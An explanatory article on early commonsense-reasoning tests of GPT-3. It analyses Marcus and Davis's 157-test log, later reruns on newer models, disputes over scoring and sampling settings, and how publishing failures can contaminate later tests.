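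Davis told GPT-3 to answer the questions it could, to say "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer, and to say "yo be real" to pure nonsense. He included one example of each in the prompt: a question about who wrote the Gettysburg Address, with its answer; a question about the name of Lincoln's barber, with the reply "I don't know"; and Hofstadter's question about pieces of sound in a cloud, with the reply "Yo be real". He then asked 25 questions and published all of them.

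| GPT-3's reply | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 14 | Whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet; whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address |
| An answer | 7 | Right that Charlemagne drank wine; wrong about an eclipse in Buffalo on 7 April 2024 |
| "Yo be real" | 4 | Whether there are as many muses as planets; the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster |

Davis counted three of the four rejections as mistakes, including the one about muses and planets. That question is unusual but has a simple answer, since there are nine muses and eight planets. GPT-3 answered seven questions and got five of them right. Davis thought it did better than chance at telling the three categories apart but was "certainly not reliable". He stressed that the sample was very small.

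These results only partly support his suspicion. GPT-3 did reject some unusual questions, but it usually replied "I don't know" to them when that was an option. In Sabeti's test of the 2020 model, GPT-3 also accepted some strange questions, such as whether a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox, which it should have rejected if it was rejecting everything unusual.

The bigger problem in Davis's test was that GPT-3 answered "I don't know" far too often. For example, it gave that answer when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. When Davis ran some of the same questions with rictic's exact prompt, which didn't offer "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously declined. The third option therefore replaced false answers with "I don't know". This is an improvement for anyone relying on the answers, but it didn't help GPT-3 work out that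 Homer couldn't have quoted Lincoln.

### Whether models know what they don't know

Part of Hofstadter's complaint can be put in a form that researchers can measure. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers that it gives with 70% confidence, for example, about 70% should be correct. For any confidence $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c$$

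A calibrated model can be wrong very often, as long as its stated confidence is low when it is wrong. Token probabilities are a poor substitute for stated confidence because a claim can be worded in many ways, and each wording may have a low probability even if the model strongly favours the claim.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 further to state its confidence after each answer to a math problem, such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". GPT-3 was poorly calibrated before this training and well calibrated afterwards. It remained moderately calibrated on problems unlike those in its training. They also found that its stated confidence responded to uncertainty in its own answers and did not just imitate human examples.

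Lin and colleagues found evidence that the improvement drew on what GPT-3 had learned in its original training, so Hofstadter's description of a system with no information about its own ignorance looks too strong. But they had to change the model's parameters to get dependable confidence levels, so their result doesn't show that a well-chosen prompt would have been enough.

Later assistants can state useful confidence levels without being trained specifically to do so. For several popular ones, their stated confidence is better calibrated than an estimate based on how often they give the same answer in repeated runs. Some have also become better at rejecting nonsense, as the Claude models' results on BullshitBench showed in late 2025.

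Admitting ignorance about an ordinary fact is a separate skill. One measure of it is how often a model guesses when it fails to give the right answer. If a model gives $W$ wrong answers and declines to answer $A$ questions, its rate of guessing is

$$h = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

The rate of guessing leaves out how many questions a model answers correctly, so a model could score 0% by declining every question. In Davis's test, GPT-3 gave two wrong answers and said "I don't know" 14 times, so its rate was only 12.5%, even though the questions it declined included whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

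## The 157 reasoning tests behind "GPT-3, Bloviator"

Marcus and Davis mostly gave GPT-3 the opening of a short story and judged what it wrote next, whereas Lacker and Sabeti asked it questions. MIT Technology Review published Marcus and Davis's results in *GPT-3, Bloviator* on 22 August 2020. They accepted that GPT-3's output was grammatical and "even impressively idiomatic", but found its understanding of the world so often wrong that "you can never really trust what it says".

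They also thought the problem was an old one. Marcus had criticised GPT-2 earlier that year, and he and Davis now wrote that GPT-2 had "exactly the same weaknesses". In their view, a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". (It was the number of parameters that had grown a hundredfold. The amount of text had grown much less.)

### The six printed examples

Marcus and Davis illustrated their argument with six failures.

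| Situation in the prompt | What GPT-3 wrote | What Marcus and Davis objected to |
|---|---|---|
| A thirsty person with a bad cold has absentmindedly added a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice | The person drinks it and is "now dead" | Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell the mixture |
| A dining table is too wide for the doorway to the living room | Remove the door by sawing it in half with a table saw | The obvious solutions are to tip the table or take its legs off |
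| A defence lawyer's suit pants are stained, but an expensive French bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears the bathing suit, and a bailiff escorts the lawyer to the courtroom | No lawyer would consider it |
| Somebody has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and asks where they are | "I have a lot of clothes." | GPT-3 evaded the question |
| Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he has one | Penny adds that Jack will get a top, and Janet says she will get him one | GPT-3 lost track of Penny's advice |
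| Somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and an unnamed man founds the Cremation Association of North America | A wrong prediction, followed by nonsense |

The table saw answer is the hardest of these to excuse. Sawing off the top half of a door doesn't widen the doorway. A table saw is also built into a bench, so it can't be used on a door that is still standing.

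Jack's top is a weaker example. Marcus and Davis took it from Eugene Charniak's 1972 PhD thesis on how a computer might understand children's stories. The intended ending was "He will make you take it back", where "it" means the new top. But the prompt stopped at "He will", and few people would guess the rest. An earlier prompt stopped at "He will make you", and GPT-3 wrote that Jack would make you a top. Marcus and Davis changed the wording because they thought the first version might be unfairly difficult. GPT-3's answer to the second version is still poor, since Penny has no reason to mention that Jack will get a top.

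The article included these six failures and one correct answer to a reworded prompt. Readers had to follow a link to find the other successes. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) contains the complete log of 157 tests, including successful runs of the table and lemonade prompts at different settings.

### How Marcus and Davis chose the tests

Summers-Stay ran almost every prompt twice, once at temperature zero and once at settings he preferred, which allowed some randomness. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, put the number of distinct examples at about 80. They marked a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and "flawed" if it was nearly correct, or barely possible but clearly not the best continuation. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and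 16 flawed continuations.

Marcus and Davis rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the stories to be difficult for the language technology of the time. They also tried the stories first on AI Dungeon, the text-adventure game, and dropped every one that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of the dropped stories. Many of the remaining stories address the reader as "you" because AI Dungeon works better with that style.

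A simple calculation shows how much the missing record matters. Suppose they kept $K$ stories and dropped $D$, and GPT-3 succeeded on a share $s$ of those they kept. If it would also have succeeded on all the dropped ones, its success rate on everything they tried would be

$$\frac{sK + D}{K + D}$$

GPT-3 succeeded on 45% of the 80 stories that were kept. If it also succeeded on 20 stories that were dropped, its overall success rate would be 56%. With 320 such stories, the rate would be 89%. Nobody can now work out which figure is closer, and both would cover only stories that two experts invented to be difficult for GPT-3.

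It isn't certain which model did the screening. Nick Walton, who developed AI Dungeon, warned on Twitter on 2 August 2020 that the game was a poor test of GPT-3 (nickwalton00, 2020). When a player entered a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first continuation, because Walton wanted to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's interface. A version of GPT-3 that he had trained further on text adventures wrote the rest.

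Marcus and Davis believed that some version of GPT-3 powered the game, and they didn't describe how they entered their stories. If they typed in each one as a custom prompt and judged the first continuation, they were removing the stories that GPT-2 could handle. In that case, GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of 157 runs on stories that GPT-2 had failed, which would suggest more progress than "only a bit". But GPT-2 might also have succeeded on some of those stories on a second try, because its output was partly random. The log has no GPT-2 results, so it can't show how much had changed between the two models.

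Marcus and Davis published the log for full disclosure and firmly discouraged researchers from using it to measure progress. However, they reran the stories on a newer model in 2022 and compared the success rates themselves. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis described his examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers, so readers can at least partly correct for the selection.

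### Repeated stories in the totals

Counting the marks under each of the log's headings shows another problem with the totals.

| Kind of reasoning | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Physical | 43 | 17 | 22 | 4 |
| Temporal | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Spatial | 12 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Perception | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Psychological | 22 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
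| Social | 30 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Tracking individuals | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Arithmetic | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

All eight of GPT-3's failures at reasoning about perception come from one scenario, in which an astronaut on the Moon looks towards the Earth during an eclipse. Marcus and Davis wrote four versions of it, and Summers-Stay ran each one twice. These failures make GPT-3 appear worse at reasoning about perception than about social life, but it succeeded on all four of the other perception tests. The grape juice scenario also counts as four failures, because the first version accidentally left out the word "juice" after "cranberry" and Summers-Stay had to run it again. Repetition helped GPT-3 on the social tests, where eight of the tests used versions of a story about returning a lost wallet and GPT-3 succeeded on six of them.

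The table does support the article's more modest claim that problems appeared in every domain tested, though it also shows successes in every domain. A list of failures on ordinary situations, even a selective one, is good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, since a user could run into any of them, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

Marcus described the limits of the evidence in similar terms in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, a June 2022 reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. He said that such limited access had allowed only "a pretty good hunch". He argued that no single example had to be perfectly solid, because the question was whether others would find the same general kinds of failure. He thought they had, and that the main conclusions of "GPT-3, Bloviator" still held.

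### Debatable marks

The log gives a reason for most failures, so readers can check the marking, some of which is strict. In one story, a restaurant has served cold tomato soup without a spoon, and the customer has tried to drink it using a pair of eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, the customer has to ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because "No one in a restaurant asks their neighbor to share a spoon." The request would be odd, but the situation is odd too, and by their own definitions something barely possible should have counted as flawed, not as a failure.

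In another story, heavy rain has soaked a sack of flour that somebody needs to bake bread. GPT-3 suggested spreading the flour on a table and putting a fan on it in one run, and spreading it on a tarp in the sun in the other. Wet flour has to be thrown out, so Marcus and Davis marked both answers as failures. But both are sensible ways to dry something, and a person who had never dealt with wet flour might well try them. Getting this one fact wrong is a much smaller mistake than sawing a door in half, but each counts as one failure.

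The marks were also inconsistent. Four runs used two versions of a story in which children on a camping trip scare off a bear and still have a problem to deal with. GPT-3 correctly named the leaking tent, or the water coming into it, every time. It then added a vague comment about the story, and the marks depended on that comment:

- A remark that the book is great for teaching children was a success.
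- A remark that the book is a reminder of a life spent avoiding problems was flawed.
- A remark that the story is a metaphor for how we deal with our problems was a success.
- A remark that the children in the story are like people was a failure.

The last remark is certainly the silliest, but all four should count as successes if the question is whether GPT-3 could keep track of the tent. A reader who cares about coherent writing might count none.

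Marcus and Davis sometimes marked generously too. They accepted the claim that a photograph of four composers "must have been taken in the 1920s", although they noted that the late 1910s were also possible. They also did not penalize GPT-3 for repeating parts of the prompt at temperature zero. There is no second marker in the log, so it is unclear how often another person would have agreed with their marks. Changing a dozen marks would still leave many clear failures, but it could easily turn the near tie between successes and failures into a lead for either.

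### Whether the prompts asked for fiction

Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made the more basic complaint that Marcus and Davis had written the openings of jokes, dreams or strange tales and then blamed GPT-3 for continuing them in the same spirit. One asked why else the lawyer would be eyeing the swimsuit before a case. Another objected to the dry cleaner's example, arguing that people asked to continue a text don't always answer a question they have just read.

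The wording of the bathing suit prompt supports them. It ended with "You decide that you should wear", so the lawyer had already made a decision, and the only clothes in the story were the stained pants and the bathing suit. The prompt also described the bathing suit as stylish and mentioned who had given it as a present. GPT-3 could have introduced another suit, but a writer who describes a bathing suit for two sentences usually means it to matter to the story. Alexander similarly wrote in *My Bet* (2022) that the story was "obviously leaning" that way.

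Alexander also discussed one of Marcus's earlier prompts for GPT-2, in which someone says they grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, and the model must fill in the language they speak fluently. As a logic problem, the best answer is English. But Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so in ordinary writing the sentence is more likely to end with another language. When Alexander tried the prompt on a later version of GPT-3, the model filled in Spanish and had the speaker describe herself as a proud Latina. When he asked what the first language of someone from Trenton most likely was, it answered English.

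The same could be true of grape juice. In the prompt, the drink looks OK, and you try to sniff it but can't smell anything because you have a cold. A writer would include these details before a poisoning, but they have no purpose in a story about a harmless drink. The second-person narration may have added to the effect, because text adventures and gamebooks also address the player as "you" and often end in sudden death. In the temperature-zero run of the corrected prompt, GPT-3 followed "You are now dead" with a moral about making sure you know what you are drinking. Marcus and Davis left the moral out of the article, although it is some of the best evidence that GPT-3 was writing a cautionary tale.

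The log includes three other versions of the story that work as rough controls, replacing the grape juice with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant and keeping almost everything else the same. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three, and Marcus and Davis marked them as successes. So GPT-3 gave the harmless drink a worse ending than bleach. At the more random settings, none of the three dangerous drinks harmed the drinker before the text stopped, but the drinker became very sick in one of the two grape juice runs. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-3 used information about each substance to produce the ending.

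But the controls don't support Marcus and Davis's first interpretation of the answer, that GPT-3 believed grape juice was poisonous. A model that responded mainly to the sniffing and the cold would also have described harm to the drinker every time. Later in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they gave this explanation, writing that GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead" because similar phrases often follow that kind of text. If so, the answer reveals very little about how GPT-3 handled grape juice. They also reported that GPT-3 called the mixture safe when they reworded the story as a multiple-choice question.

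To separate the two explanations, Marcus and Davis would have needed to change the opening as well as the substance. In a cheerful story with no sniffing, grape juice should be harmless if the ominous details caused the death, and bleach should still be dangerous if GPT-3 knew what bleach does. They could also have kept the ominous opening and tried orange juice or water, since grape juice was the only harmless addition they tested. Asking people to continue the same openings would have shown whether human writers also kill the drinker.

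Marcus and Davis thought that a genuinely intelligent agent would instead reason about whether the mixture was safe. Some people on Hacker News agreed. One argued that wording would matter less to a system with real understanding, and another complained that the appeal to fiction could "justify it outputting anything at all". That objection is fair if people appeal to fiction only after seeing a bad answer, but it is weaker if they use the idea to predict something new, such as a different ending for a cheerful opening.

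Knowing that grape juice is safe also doesn't settle how the story should end. A human writer could know this and still recognise a poisoning plot, but a good writer would probably deal with the conflict, perhaps by giving the drinker an allergy or turning the story into a joke. As fiction, GPT-3's ending fits the mood of the opening but ignores its central fact, because it kills the drinker without explaining how grape juice could be fatal.

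Summers-Stay's comparison of GPT-3 to an improv actor who "has never left home but only read about the world in books" fits this behaviour well. An actor given the grape juice scene might play a death because the scene seems to call for one, so the performance wouldn't reveal what he knew about juice. Summers-Stay concluded that nobody should take medical advice from an actor playing a doctor. That could be true even if the Hacker News commenters were right about the prompt.

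Other failures in the log are much harder to explain as storytelling. GPT-3 wrote that someone with 15 trophies who sells five and adds one has 15 left. In a story about seven people at a party, it lost track of a guest named George in both runs.

The most revealing case may be one that Marcus and Davis marked as a success. They asked GPT-3 to continue a story about mailing an eight-inch plate when the only box measures five by five by two inches. At temperature zero, it wrote that you will have to pack the plate in a box that is too small. They then changed the box to twelve by twelve by four inches, and GPT-3 began with the same sentence. It then recommended a lot of packing material "to fill the empty space", which is good advice for the larger box but contradicts the claim that the box is too small. The words "the only box you have" may have suggested an unsuitable box whatever its size.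 That would clearly illustrate what Marcus and Davis meant by following word patterns instead of the situation, and this case is better evidence for their view than the grape juice example.

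## Reruns of the reasoning tests, 2020 to 2026

Other people soon reran Marcus and Davis's test stories, first on GPT-3 with different prompts or settings and later on newer models. If GPT-3 fails a story and then passes it with a new prompt or settings, the original prompt or settings were at least part of the problem. A pass by a later model doesn't show this, because GPT-3 might have failed with every prompt. Most of the well-known reruns used a later model, and some also changed the prompt or settings, so they are better evidence of how much the models improved than of who was right in 2020.

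### Marcus's GPT-2 sentences

In January 2020, before GPT-3 existed, Marcus gave GPT-2 the openings of some simple sentences and published its bad completions. Scott Alexander quoted nine of them in *My Bet* and tried the same openings on a 2022 version of GPT-3.

| Opening | GPT-2 | The 2022 model | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five | Three | Right |
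| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 | Four | Right |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | On an "old genie" in a tower in England | In my purse | Wrong |
| How much is left after a bottle breaks and its water runs out | A few drops of beer | A third of a litre | Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | You get sick of it fast | You will probably die | Right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | The foot will cramp up | The foot will bleed | Doubtful |
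| Growing up in Mykonos | Speaks Creole | Speaks Greek | Right |
| Growing up in Trenton | Speaks Spanish | Speaks Spanish | Doubtful |
| Growing up in Hamburg | Speaks English | Speaks German, but not as a native | Right |

Alexander counted five to seven right answers, depending on how strictly they were judged. He thought bad wording explained most of the rest. People who mention where their keys are "now" usually mean that the keys have moved, so he reworded that test. Asked where keys left on a table in a bar would be the next morning, the model answered that they would be gone. When he rewrote the prompt as a plain question, with "Q:" and "A:" in front of the two lines, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar. This rerun used the same model with a new prompt, so it shows that the wording had caused the failure, although Alexander needed three wordings to get the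 answer he already had in mind.

People had put similar questions to GPT-3 itself in July 2020. Gwern Branwen tried Marcus's examples on it. A LessWrong user then ran a shorter test and reported that Branwen's had been more thorough and had produced the same results. The user's prompt introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers correctly even when the questions are silly, and GPT-3 had to write Hawking's replies.

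| Question to "Hawking" | GPT-3's reply |
|---|---|
| Two plates with one cookie each | Two |
| Three plates with one cookie each | Eight |
| Three plates with two cookies each | Six |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | It will be crushed |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | You will die |
| A is bigger than B, and B than C: which is bigger, A or C? | A |

After giving the wrong answer of eight, GPT-3 also wrote the questioner's next line, in which the questioner politely corrected Hawking and gave the total as three. The user concluded that GPT-3 knew more than it showed. The correction is good evidence that GPT-3 could produce the right total, but someone relying on GPT-3 to learn the total would have had to choose between two answers. The user recalled only one reroll (a fresh attempt at the same reply) and attributed it to the program freezing.

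This test changed both the model and the prompt. Finding out whether Marcus's bare sentences had held GPT-2 back would have required giving GPT-2 the Hawking introduction too. The transcript also looks like one from AI Dungeon, where GPT-2 wrote the first continuation of a custom prompt, so GPT-3 may not have written every reply.

Users couldn't always reproduce each other's successes. On LessWrong, one user couldn't get GPT-3 to say how many cookies there are on four plates with two on each. A second user laid the problem out like a textbook question, under the heading "Exercise 11", and GPT-3 answered eight. The first user then made 20 attempts, apparently with the same layout, before getting an eight, and even that answer began with the statement that there were four cookies. Most of the other attempts gave four. If the real success rate was about 5%, the second user may have been lucky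 to get eight on a single try, or the settings may have differed.

A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* thought it unsurprising that people who did different things got different results. The commenter wanted a button that would share an output with all its settings and save the alternative completions that the user or best-of ranking had rejected. Few of the 2020 reruns include such a record.

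### Reruns of the August stories in 2020

The best-documented 2020 reruns of the August stories are in Marcus and Davis's own log. For two of the failures that Marcus and Davis (2020) printed, one of the two settings Summers-Stay used produced a sensible ending and the other didn't. In GPT-3's ending to the table story, the door was sawed in half at temperature zero, but the table was taken apart when the setting allowed some randomness. The lemonade story ended sensibly at temperature zero. GPT-3 could therefore continue both stories sensibly, and the printed failures depended on the settings.

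In the grape juice story, restoring the missing word "juice" made no difference at temperature zero, but GPT-3 answered the multiple-choice version correctly. This fits the idea that GPT-3 was following the kind of document it was given.

Tests with many items give stronger evidence for the effect of prompts, because one lucky completion can't change the result by much. Branwen's *GPT-3* reports that better prompting raised GPT-3's score to above 70% on the test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The score in OpenAI's own paper had been close to chance, so most of that weakness came from the prompt. Branwen's page also cites a 2021 finding by Reynolds and McDonell that a bare prompt with the labels "French:" and "English:" did better at translation from French than OpenAI's prompt with ten examples, apparently because GPT-3 treated the examples as a story to continue.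 Both results show that experts at OpenAI had underestimated their own model by prompting it badly, though they don't show that GPT-3 could have tracked the guests at Marcus and Davis's party.

### The exchange of June 2022

In the same 2022 post, Alexander retried the six failures from "GPT-3, Bloviator". He counted four right answers, one half-right and one wrong, and argued that the flaws Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two. Davis and Marcus responded by running the whole collection, without the duplicates, on text-davinci-002, the instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Their 80 tests included the same six situations.

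| Story | Alexander's result | Davis and Marcus's result |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | You take a sip to see if it ruins the taste. Right | It won't taste great but will probably be fine. Flawed |
| Table and doorway | Remove the table's legs. Right | Turn the table sideways. Success |
| Bathing suit | Wear it and ask the court for leniency. Half right | Wear it, since the court may allow it in an emergency or in hot weather. Failure |
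| Jack's top | "He will like a bottom." Wrong | "He will make you buy him a top." Failure |
| Dry cleaner's | The clothes are at the dry cleaner's. Right | The same. Success |
| Lemonade | The ash makes it more bitter, so you pour it out. Right | The ashes get into the lemonade. Success |

The two sides gave different marks to nearly identical answers about the bathing suit. Davis and Marcus explained that the answer they got contained an extra absurdity, that a court would admit a lawyer in a bathing suit because of the heat. For Jack's top, they compared Alexander's wrong answer with their own failure, but they had run two versions. The other version seems to have stopped at "He will", as Alexander's did, and they marked the model's continuation, "like a book", as a success.

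Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, argued even about the lemonade answer, which everybody had marked as right. One had claimed that the model couldn't predict what happens when you stir a drink with a cigarette, because nobody had ever written about it. Another replied that the model had just predicted a bad taste, as a person would, and that its only mistake was to confuse bitter with sour. A third expected shreds of tobacco and wet paper, and a fourth pointed out that nothing in the story indicated the cigarette was lit, so there might not be any ash.

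The totals for the whole collection changed less than Alexander's six would suggest.

| Run | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 157 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) |
| June 2022 | 80 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) |

Davis and Marcus acknowledged that the newer model was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or wander off the subject, and that its mistakes were subtler. It also correctly named the three guests left at the party, including George. But on a strict count of successes they saw "only a slight improvement". Even a slight improvement is uncertain with so few tests. If every test were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates would be

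$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{157} + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{80}} \approx 0.07$$

The difference of five percentage points is smaller than this, so the totals are compatible with both no change and a fairly large one.

### Why retesting only failures is misleading

Davis and Marcus accused Alexander of "tipping the scales" by retesting only the stories that GPT-3 had failed. On those he could find improvement but never decline. Suppose the old model passed a share $s$ of all the tests. The new model passes a share $g$ of those the old one failed, and no longer passes a share $l$ of those the old one passed. The success rate then changes by

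$$\Delta = (1 - s)\,g - s\,l$$

Alexander's method measures $g$, which can't be negative. He had no information about $l$.

Their example of a decline was a sum about six frogs on a log, where two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly gave seven in 2020, but the 2022 model gave five and put a blank line before its answer, as on a worksheet. At a temperature of 0.7, another try might have given seven, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the newer model was worse at this sum. By the same reasoning, one right answer reported by Alexander doesn't prove that a problem had gone away.

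The first 22 stories in the 2022 list show the effect on a larger scale, because they can be matched with the results that Marcus and Davis published in 2020. (One of them ran only at temperature zero in 2020, and the grape juice run with the missing word is left out.)

| Run | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature zero | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| 2020, with some randomness | 2 | 13 | 6 |
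| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Retesting at temperature zero only the eight stories without an earlier success would have found two new successes and no losses. Retesting all 22 stories also reveals the loss of eight of the 14 earlier successes, so the total falls from 14 to eight. The objection to Alexander's method was therefore correct, and the problem made a real difference on Marcus and Davis's own data.

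The table also gives reason to doubt their conclusion. Their 45% for 2020 combines two settings, while the 2022 run used only one, with a temperature of 0.7. At the same temperature, in the random setting of 2020, the older model had two successes on these stories, compared with eight in 2022. The "slight improvement" in the totals may therefore hide a large improvement at similar settings. A fair comparison would have run the new model at temperature zero too.

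### Other differences between the two runs

Davis and Marcus also marked more strictly in 2022. In 2020 they had not counted repetition against GPT-3, but now they marked an answer as flawed if it had a significant stylistic error. The new model correctly finished a sentence about having a great view in a theatre because you sat behind someone short, but then repeated the whole sentence. It also wrote a good ending for a passage by Thomas Mann about a dog chasing a hare, but then copied some earlier lines. Both answers would probably have counted as successes under the old rule, raising the 2022 success rate from 50% to 52.5%.

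Longer answers gave the models more chances to make mistakes. When GPT-3 had to continue a story about drinking soup with a fork in 2020, it wrote that this was impossible and that you can't eat it, and Marcus and Davis accepted that. The 2022 model said that the soup was too thick and then offered advice about straws and waiters, which they marked as a failure. In another story, the model had a woman adopt a dog from a family whose daughter was allergic to it. Davis and Marcus thought it was "doing great" until the last few words, in which the dog and the daughter became best friends. If a model has a 5% chance of a mistake in each sentence, a one-sentence answer is free of mistakes 95% of the time and an eight-sentence answer only 66% of the time. A strict marker could therefore see no progress in a model that makes fewer mistakes per sentence but writes longer answers.

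Part of this length probably came from the instruction training. The model often finished the sentence in the story and then switched to giving advice, as if a user had asked for help. In the story about a lawyer who walks into the wrong courtroom, it wrote "What do you do?" and then answered the question. The comparison therefore can't separate better reasoning from a change in the kind of text the model tended to write.

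The choice of stories probably helped the newer model. Marcus and Davis had dropped the stories that AI Dungeon, which ran on models from 2020 or earlier, handled well. Stories chosen for the weaknesses of older models are likely to be easier for a model with different weaknesses. Marcus and Davis also marked both runs themselves. They knew which model had written each answer and had already argued in public that such models don't understand the world. However, they published every answer, so anyone who distrusts the marks can redo them.

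Some of the failures were unambiguous. The 2022 model got all four versions of the eclipse story wrong, as GPT-3 had in 2020. During a solar eclipse on Earth, an astronaut on the near side of the Moon would see a sunlit Earth with the Moon's small shadow crossing it. During a lunar eclipse, she would see a dark Earth blocking the Sun. From the far side, she couldn't see the Earth during either eclipse. For the solar eclipse seen from the near side, the model described a black disk where the Sun should be, which is close to the right answer for the lunar eclipse. For the astronaut on the far side, it described the Moon's shadow moving across the Earth.

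Davis tried these four stories again on a model of the same period in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, this time ending each with a question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", which often helps a model with reasoning problems. All four answers were still wrong. For the near-side solar eclipse, the model again put the dark Earth in front of the Sun. A single attempt with one phrase can't rule out that a better prompt would work, but it shows that the problem was harder to fix than the one with the keys.

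### The suspicion that OpenAI had patched the failures

A few months before this exchange, the economist Gary Smith had offered a less flattering explanation for the improvement. In January 2022 he asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. He got two yeses, one no, and a question about whether he had a TV. He asked twice more on 18 March, and GPT-3 advised against it both times. He also tried two of Marcus and Davis's stories. GPT-3 now solved the wide-table problem by serving dinner in the dining room, and it wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse.

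Smith had read about the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, and he suspected they were writing good answers to questions GPT-3 had publicly failed. His suspicion grew when several answers changed overnight. He had asked whether he should grade his students with random numbers. GPT-3's answer on 18 March was that there was no definitive answer, and on 19 March it was that he should not. The statistician Andrew Gelman reported this on his blog, under a title about an army of humans fixing GPT-3's bad answers.

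OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson told Katyanna Quach of The Register that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Commenters on Gelman's blog suggested instead that Smith had switched models without noticing. The cautious answers of 18 March matched what text-davinci-001 still produced, and the more direct ones of 19 March matched text-davinci-002. Anyone could check this by running both models at temperature zero. Smith accepted that he was wrong about the contractors, and Gelman changed the title and added a correction.

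The run of 80 stories is further reason to doubt that OpenAI or anyone else was patching published failures. The new model still failed 32 of Marcus and Davis's stories, which had been online for almost two years. The successes don't look like memorised answers either. Smith, Alexander, and Davis and Marcus each got a different solution to the table problem: eating in the dining room, removing the legs, and turning the table sideways. Alexander also wrote in *My Bet* that he had checked each of the nine GPT-2 sentences with a similar example of his own and found no sign of cheating, although he didn't print those examples.

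OpenAI's denial covered editing answers but not training on the questions. Branwen pointed out in the comments on Gelman's blog that OpenAI said it might use customers' data to improve its models. A user could have reported a bad answer, and further training could have corrected it without anyone singling out Smith. Branwen thought this would be good as long as the model also improved on questions that nobody had reported.

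### What publication does to a test

A published failure can end up in training data by accident, because companies collect much of that data from the web. A model could learn the right answers from Marcus and Davis's article, which explains that grape juice is safe and that one can tip a table or take off its legs. But the article also prints a bad ending after each story, and a model that had memorised those endings would be more likely to write that the drinker dies.

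Suppose a model can solve a share $g$ of such problems by reasoning, and has picked up the answer to a share $m$ of the others from published discussions. Its success rate on the published versions is

$$P = g + (1 - g)\,m$$

A model with $g = 0.5$ and $m = 0.8$ would pass 90% of the published tests but only half of a fresh set. A high score on old examples is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless the model scores similarly on new variants. Failures on old examples remain more informative, because they show that exposure to an answer that had been on the web for years wasn't enough for the model to get the problem right.

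Marcus's replies to Alexander put less weight on particular examples. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to a given example had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but disputed that this amounted to understanding. According to Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed. He claimed only that the next version of a model usually fixes the flaws people have found in the current one.

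The two claims are compatible, and later results were consistent with both. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a LessWrong user gave it the nine sentences and six stories from Alexander's post, asked for short answers, and judged all 15 correct. Marcus was soon discussing new failures, including questions about the third word or letter of a sentence. Commenters on the LessWrong test objected that the old examples were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. One reported that GPT-4 answered equally well when he or she reworded a couple of them, and that it couldn't recall Marcus's prompts when asked. The reworded examples are some evidence that GPT-4 wasn't relying on memory, but there were only a couple, and a model can benefit from a text it can't recite.

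Nobody seems to have published a run of the full set of stories on a model from 2025 or 2026. The old examples still come up in arguments. In a 2025 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus wrote that his main claim in 2022 had been that scaling up training data alone wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning, and that this still seemed true. A reader replied by quoting his earlier remark that GPT-2's answers were highly unreliable and mentioning his examples. GPT-4 passed all 15 of the best-known examples, so a current model would very probably pass them too, but the result would reveal little because they have been public for so long. The eclipse stories would make a better test if somebody moved the astronaut to Mars or had her watch a different eclipse, so that the model had to work out the positions again.

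## Sampling settings and the verdicts they changed

Summers-Stay ran most of the August 2020 stories through GPT-3 twice, using the same prompt with different settings. One run used a temperature of zero, and the other used the settings he preferred for his own work, which were a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.9 and a frequency penalty of 0.5. The log that Marcus and Davis published is therefore also a rough, unplanned experiment on the settings.

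### The same stories at two settings

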